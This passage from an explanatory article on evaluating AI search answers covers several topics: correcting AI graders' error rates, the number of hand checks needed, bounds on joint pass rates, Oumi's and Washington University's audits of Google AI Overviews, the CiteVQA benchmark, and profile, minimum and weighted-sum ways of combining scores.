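Hiding information from graders slows grading, because four sheets take longer than one and a grader without an answer key has to look up the facts independently. The hidden reasoning can also contain useful evidence, as it did for DeepSeek. Hiding information also doesn't remove what a grader already knows. Someone who remembers that the museum opened in 1986 may mark 1987 as unsupported even when the cited blog plainly gives that year.

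An evaluator can test whether citations affect correctness scores by having graders score the same answers with and without their links. If the scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs under the same conditions, the links are affecting the graders' judgement.

### Correcting for known errors

Even a blind grader makes mistakes, but an evaluator who knows how often can correct the overall score. For support, *sensitivity* is the share of supported claims that the grader marks as supported. *Specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it marks as unsupported. The grader's "supported" pile contains the supported claims it recognised and the unsupported ones it let through:

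observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader marks 67% of claims as supported, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The true rate is (0.67 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.75, or about 69%. Of 1,000 claims, the grader wrongly rejects about 69 and wrongly accepts about 46, so most of the mistakes cancel out in the overall rate.

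These errors don't always cancel out. With the same grader, an observed rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 20%, and an observed 80% to a true 87%. The grader also shrinks differences between systems, so a 6-point gap in its scores corresponds to a true gap of 8 points. An observed rate above 90% would imply a true rate above 100%, which is a sign of sampling error or of wrong figures for sensitivity and specificity.

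The correction works badly with a poor grader. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, its sensitivity and specificity added up to only about 1.10. The formula divides by that sum minus 1, or about 0.10, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 10 points in the corrected rate.

The error rates used to correct a grader's results also have to come from the same kind of material as the answers being graded. In a set of answers to school maths problems, 94% were right, but Qwen3-8B accepted only 74% without the reasoning. Correcting that figure with its error rates from the factual questions would lower it to 70%, further from the truth. Error rates measured on one system's answers may not suit another's either, since more persuasive writing can raise a grader's acceptance rate.

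### How many items to check by hand

The error rates come from hand checks, and small checks leave a lot of doubt. Suppose people check 25 of a grader's verdicts and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *e*)^25. Setting that to 5% gives

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

A grader that is wrong 11% of the time would pass this check about one time in 20. Ruling out smaller error rates with the same confidence requires a much larger sample.

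| Verdicts checked without finding a mistake | Error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A few mistakes in the sample raise the upper limit on the error rate further. In the Washington University audit of AI Overviews, people found two mistakes among 40 claims that the grader had marked as supported, so the error rate for such claims could be as high as about 15%.

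Small samples also make the correction less precise. If the specificity of 0.85 came from the grader catching 17 of 20 unsupported claims, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.97. The corrected rate would then be between 56% and 74%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

An evaluator can avoid the formula by checking a random sample of the claims the grader accepted and another of those it rejected. Suppose 93% of the accepted claims and 21% of the rejected ones are supported. The true rate is then 0.67 × 93% + 0.33 × 21%, or about 69% again. Checking only the accepted claims would have missed the supported ones that the grader rejected and put the rate at 62%.

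## Combining the results into a verdict

If 90% of a system's answers are correct, 65% are supported and 60% are well sourced, anywhere from 15% to 60% of them could pass all three tests. The share depends on how often the same answer fails more than one test, which the three averages don't show.

Take 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, 35 lack support and 40 have poor sources. If no answer fails more than one test, 85 answers fail something and 15 pass everything. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 40 poorly sourced answers include all the wrong and unsupported ones, and 60 pass. In general,

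highest possible joint share = lowest of the separate shares

lowest possible joint share = 100% − sum of the failure rates, or 0% if that is negative.

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. Multiplying the three averages gives 35%, which is right only if passing one test has no bearing on passing the others. Adding a fourth test that 75% of answers pass would widen the range to 0–60%.

To find the joint share, an evaluator has to score every answer on every test and count the ones that pass them all. Evaluators usually measure correctness per answer, support per claim and source quality per link, so they need a rule for turning the last two into a score for each answer. One workable rule is that an answer counts as supported if its cited pages support every claim in it, and as well sourced if at least one page that supports the direct answer is also reliable. If the reliable page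 didn't have to support the direct answer, an overview could pass by citing a blog that gives the museum's opening year and a respectable newspaper that never mentions the museum.

### How Oumi tested Google's overviews

Oumi scored correctness and support jointly when it tested AI Overviews for the New York Times. Webb describes the procedure:

1. A program that imitated a person using a browser typed SimpleQA's questions into Google. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.
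2. It expanded the overview, took a screenshot and recorded the links. Another model turned the screenshot into text.
3. Most links under an overview lead to a particular passage on a page. The program downloaded each page and extracted that passage.
4. GPT-5 compared the overview with the answer key.
5. HallOumi++, Oumi's own model for detecting unsupported claims, checked every claim in the overview against the passages.
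6. People checked a small sample of the graders' verdicts.

Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers to the hardest questions, and again in February 2026 with Gemini 3. It assessed an overview only if all its links led to passages the program could find. In February that left 1,609 of the 4,326 questions, or 37%.

| Gemini 3 overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
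| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

Of the overviews, 91% were correct, but fewer than half of those were fully supported. Webb calls the 39% that were both correct and fully supported "trustworthy". By that definition, the other 61% were untrustworthy, although the figure in the post's title is 50%.

The overviews made 4,876 claims, about three each, and the passages supported 67% of them. The rate was about 68% in correct overviews and roughly half in incorrect ones, so support and correctness are only loosely related.

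### The press's 37% and 56%

Oumi also compared the two models on 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both rounds.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 94% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The New York Times article on the study, which the Miami Herald also ran, gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeats this. In Oumi's chart, these percentages are shares of all 158 questions, which is why 52% and 37% add up to 89%. As shares of the correct answers, they should be 42% (37/89) and 60% (56/94). The mistake makes both models look slightly better than they were and hardly affects the trend. In the larger February sample, 842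 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) had an unsupported claim, so the published 56% happens to be about right for Gemini 3.

More seriously, the article puts these figures next to accuracy rates of 85% and 91%, which it attributes to 4,326 searches. A reader cannot tell that the change in support comes from fewer than 4% of the questions. The rise in correct answers amounts to about eight questions, and the fall in fully supported ones to about 22. If the two rounds were separate random samples and nothing had changed, a difference as large as the first would occur about 11% of the time, and one as large as the second about 1%. The loss of support is probably real for questions like these.

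Its cause is unclear, though Webb suggests that models trained to reason may hallucinate more. Longer overviews could have much the same effect. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being supported by a source, an overview with three claims has a 51% chance of being fully supported, and one with five claims has a 33% chance. Webb doesn't give the number of claims in the Gemini 2 overviews, so nobody outside Oumi can rule out this explanation.

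### Google's reply

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Google's objections at more length than the New York Times did. A Google spokesperson said the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and didn't reflect real searches.

Errors in the answer key matter less than Google implies. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, as OpenAI estimated, they could account for up to 48 of the 137 overviews marked incorrect. Accuracy would then be about 94%, and the share both correct and fully supported could rise to at most 42%. The errors can't explain the missing support, because the support check doesn't use the key. Webb's defence, that Gemini models' scores on the original test are within about three points of their scores on Google's cleaned-up version, is weak because Google's team also dropped the easiest questions,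 which hid the effect of fixing the others.

Google uses AI graders itself, which weakens the objection to them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* quotes Google's documentation as saying that automated evaluations check whether the linked pages support individual claims. But Oumi's hand check covered only 25 correct overviews. HallOumi made no false positive judgements on them and about 3% false negative ones, though Webb doesn't define either term. With no errors in 25 items, the true error rate could still be 11%. But even if HallOumi++ had wrongly failed 11% of the 842 overviews, the share that were correct and fully supported would rise only from 39% to 45%. Webb also promises high statistical confidence without giving a margin of error, and names the correctness grader as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

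Google's objection to the questions is stronger, because few people ask Google who won an obscure engineering award in 2010. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this point was "somewhat valid", but insisted that outsiders need to run such tests. The objection certainly applies to the claim that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this assumes every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the Washington University audit of trending searches, the figure drops to about 7 million, and it would drop further if real questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

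Oumi also has something to gain from the result. It sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and the post reporting the study offers readers free credits. HallOumi++ wasn't public when the post appeared, so outsiders couldn't repeat the support check. Google has an even larger commercial interest. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, complained to Ortiz that Google hadn't published independently verified accuracy figures. Because both companies have a commercial interest, it makes sense to ask for the overviews, the passages and the verdicts.

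Two of Oumi's choices affect the 39% more than anything in Google's reply. Oumi gave HallOumi++ only the linked passages, so it would fail a claim that the same page supports two paragraphs further down. Webb's reason is that Google presents these passages as its sources, and nobody outside Google knows what else Gemini read. The full-support test also counts side claims, so an overview that correctly gives 1986, with a link that supports the date, fails if it adds an unsupported ticket price. The study therefore doesn't show how often a user could confirm the direct answer from the links. That share could be well above 39%, and it is what someone with a single question would most like to know.

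### Why another audit found far fewer unsupported claims

In the Washington University audit, 11% of claims were unsupported, compared with 33% in Oumi's. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* gave its grader the full text of the cited pages as well as the linked passages, which should explain part of the gap. Its searches were also about current events and other popular topics, for which a page that states the fact is usually easy to find, while SimpleQA's questions are obscure by design. The two audits used different graders too.

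They also divided the text differently, with Washington University's grader splitting each overview into about 13 claims and Oumi's into about three. If a sentence contains four facts and one lacks support, an evaluator who checks whole sentences records a 100% failure rate, while one who checks each fact records 25%.

The difference between the audits nearly disappears at the level of whole overviews, even though the claim rates alone make the problem look three times as large in one audit as in the other. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of Washington University's overviews and in between 39% and 48% of Oumi's, depending on how many of Oumi's incorrect overviews were fully supported. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the overviews answered different questions. Washington University's figure may also be somewhat too high, because its software missed 273 facts in a sample of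 100 overviews and nobody checked those facts for support.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a joint score into the benchmark itself. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages each. A model receives images of the pages, answers the question, and draws a box around each paragraph, table or picture it used as evidence.

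To build the evidence key, an automated process gathers the passages that together answer each question, then hides them one at a time from a strong model. If the model can no longer answer, the hidden passage counts as crucial evidence. Ma and colleagues also discarded questions that a model could answer without the document, which removes some of the questions that are easiest to answer from memory.

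An AI grader gives each answer a mark from 0 to 5, and does the same for how well the boxed evidence supports it. The joint score, which Ma and colleagues call Strict Attributed Accuracy, counts an answer only if

answer mark ≥ 4, and either evidence mark ≥ 4 or at least 60% of the crucial evidence found.

A box matches a piece of evidence if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. It is fair to allow an alternative way to earn the evidence mark, since a document may state the same fact in two places.

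GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score of the 20 models, 87.1, but a joint score of only 59.0. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the percentage of answers that were right but badly cited, because the 87.1 is the average mark multiplied by 20, while the 59.0 is the percentage of answers that passed. An average mark of 4.36 out of 5 could mean that every answer got at least a 4, or that 68% got a 5 and the rest got a 3. The share of answers that were right but badly cited could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 41%, assuming all the marks are whole numbers. The same calculation for two other models gives very different ranges.

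| Model | Answer score | Joint score | Right answers with bad evidence, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 9–41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 0–24% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 47–83% |

Qwen3.6-Plus certainly has an evidence problem, while Gemini's could be small. A later paper, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), uses a better statistic, the share of correct answers that lack proper evidence. Anyone who publishes a joint score should also report this share.

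Ma and colleagues considered whether the models had found the right evidence but drawn the boxes badly. Imprecise boxes caused only 1–5% of the failures, while boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong item caused 35–52%. The remaining failures were wrong answers. This breakdown doesn't quite settle the question, because in one example Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but some of its boxes contained blank paper. That looks more like trouble with coordinates than reliance on the wrong passage.

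There is also reason for some caution about the ranking. Ma and colleagues used a Gemini model to help gather the evidence, and Gemini models took the top two places on the joint score. The AI grader, Qwen3-VL-235B, was itself ranked first among the open models. Either fact could affect the order of models with similar scores, but neither explains a gap as large as the one between 76.0 and 17.5.

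### A worked audit of 200 answers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator puts 200 questions to a search-based system and scores every answer on four tests. The answer has to match the answer key, the pages it cites have to support every claim, at least one page supporting the direct answer has to be credible, and the system has to give the right answer in all five reruns.

| Test | Answers that pass it | Answers that pass it and all the tests above | Answers that fail only this test |
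|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Supported | 130 | 120 | 30 |
| Well sourced | 120 | 80 | 34 |
| Right in five reruns | 150 | 68 | 12 |

Of the 200 answers, 68 (34%) pass every test. From the first column alone, we could only tell that this share was between 0% and 60%. The first three tests have the same averages as the example at the start of this section, and 80 answers (40%) pass all three.

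Multiplying does work if each rate covers only the answers that passed the earlier tests: 180/200 × 120/180 × 80/120 × 68/80 = 34%. Many evaluators stop scoring an answer once it fails, which saves time but leaves them with only the middle column. From that column alone, a developer could wrongly conclude that support is the biggest problem, because 60 answers drop out there and only 40 at the next test. But half of those 60 also fail another test. If nothing else changed, perfect support would raise the number of answers that pass everything from 68 to 98, and perfect sources would raise it to 102. Evaluators can work this out only if they keep scoring answers after they fail.

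Since 200 questions are only a sample, the 34% has a margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 200) ≈ 6.6 percentage points.

The true share is plausibly between 27% and 41%. If a rival system passed 40% of a separate set of 200 questions, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points, too wide to show which system was better. Giving both systems the same questions usually narrows the margin.

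The interval covers only sampling error. It leaves out grading mistakes, which accumulate in a joint score. If each of the four graders wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, all four will pass only 81% of a perfect system's answers. The joint share also depends on the number of reruns. Of the 80 answers that reached the last test, 68 passed, which is about what to expect if each had a 97% chance of being right on each run. With ten reruns instead of five, about 59 would pass, and the joint share would fall to around 30% for the same system. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of reruns along with the joint share.

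### Profile, minimum or weighted sum

There are three common ways to turn several scores into a decision. A profile lists them and leaves the judgement to the reader. A minimum rejects anything that scores below a set level on any measure. A weighted sum adds the scores up, so a high one can make up for a low one. These methods can easily lead to different decisions about the same two systems.

| Measure | Bold system | Careful system |
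|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 88% |
| Supported | 50% | 85% |
| Well sourced | 60% | 80% |
| Right in five reruns | 95% | 85% |

With equal weights, the careful system wins by 84.5 to 75.3. If correctness gets 70% of the weight and the other measures get 10% each, the bold system wins by 87.7 to 86.6. The order changes when correctness gets about 65% of the weight. A seller can therefore pick weights that put its own product first, and the buyer's only real protection is to set the weights before seeing any results.

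If the minimum is 80% on each measure, the bold system fails and the careful one passes. But the careful system only just passes on sources, and its true score there could be below 80%, because the margin of error on 200 answers is more than 5 points. Even with a pass on every measure, the formula at the start shows that the careful system might pass all four tests on as few as 38% of its answers. A buyer who needs answers that pass all four should also set a minimum for the share that do.

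For a trivia query, a weighted sum with nearly all the weight on correctness is enough. A wrong answer loses someone a point in a pub quiz, and a system's good record can reasonably make up for a useless link. Someone who wants to know when the Marley museum opened would do better with the bold system, as long as they don't plan to check the answer.

An answer to a medical question should have to meet a minimum on every measure. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Google replied that many of The Guardian's examples were incomplete screenshots, and that from what it could tell they linked to reputable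 sources. In a weighted sum, those links would earn points that partly offset the dangerous advice, but a minimum on every measure prevents this. Side claims need to pass too, because a correct diagnosis with a wrong dose can still hurt someone. If an answer fails any test, the patient should ask a doctor instead of weighing its other merits.

For a legal filing, the minimum has to be 100%, meaning every cited case must be real, say what the filing claims, and still be good law. Reliability across reruns hardly matters at this stage, because the court will read one fixed document. It matters earlier, when the firm decides whether checking the system's drafts takes less time than writing its own.

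The buyer should start with a profile that includes the joint share, because different departments may need different things from the same product. The buyer can then set minimums to rule out systems that would be unsafe for the intended use. A weighted sum is useful only for ranking the remaining systems, and the buyer should change the weights a little to see if the same system still wins. If it doesn't, price is probably a better way to decide.

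### Whether one score would do

Scoring every measure takes a lot of work, and good systems tend to do well on several of them. If the measures rise and fall together, an evaluator could reasonably merge them or keep only the one that is easiest to score.

Some results do link better evidence to better answers. In the CiteVQA results, answers tended to improve with the evidence once the evidence score passed 30 out of 100. When Ma and colleagues gave four models only the pages with the evidence, the average answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. In Oumi's results, correct overviews also had a higher share of supported claims than incorrect ones.

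But these relationships are too weak for one measure to replace another. Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were within 0.2 points of each other on answers but 58.5 points apart on the joint score. Between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, correctness and full support moved in opposite directions on the same questions. Sources were also a poor guide to correctness. According to the New York Times article, accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%. If those are shares of overviews, a Facebook link should lower a reader's confidence in an answer only from 91% to about 88%.

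Many answers can pass one test and fail the other even when the two tests are as strongly correlated as their pass rates allow. If 90% of answers are correct and 65% are supported, at least 25% must be correct without support. The correlation between the two tests can't exceed about 0.45 in that case, and the 25% remain even at that limit. A single score would hide these answers, which a reader can't verify from the links.

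Merging is easier to defend when two tests nearly always produce the same result. An evaluator can check this by running both on a few hundred answers and counting the disagreements. If there are only two or three, and none would do serious harm, the cheaper test is probably enough for routine monitoring. The evaluator would have to repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model, since a comparison made before Gemini 3's release might not have held afterwards.
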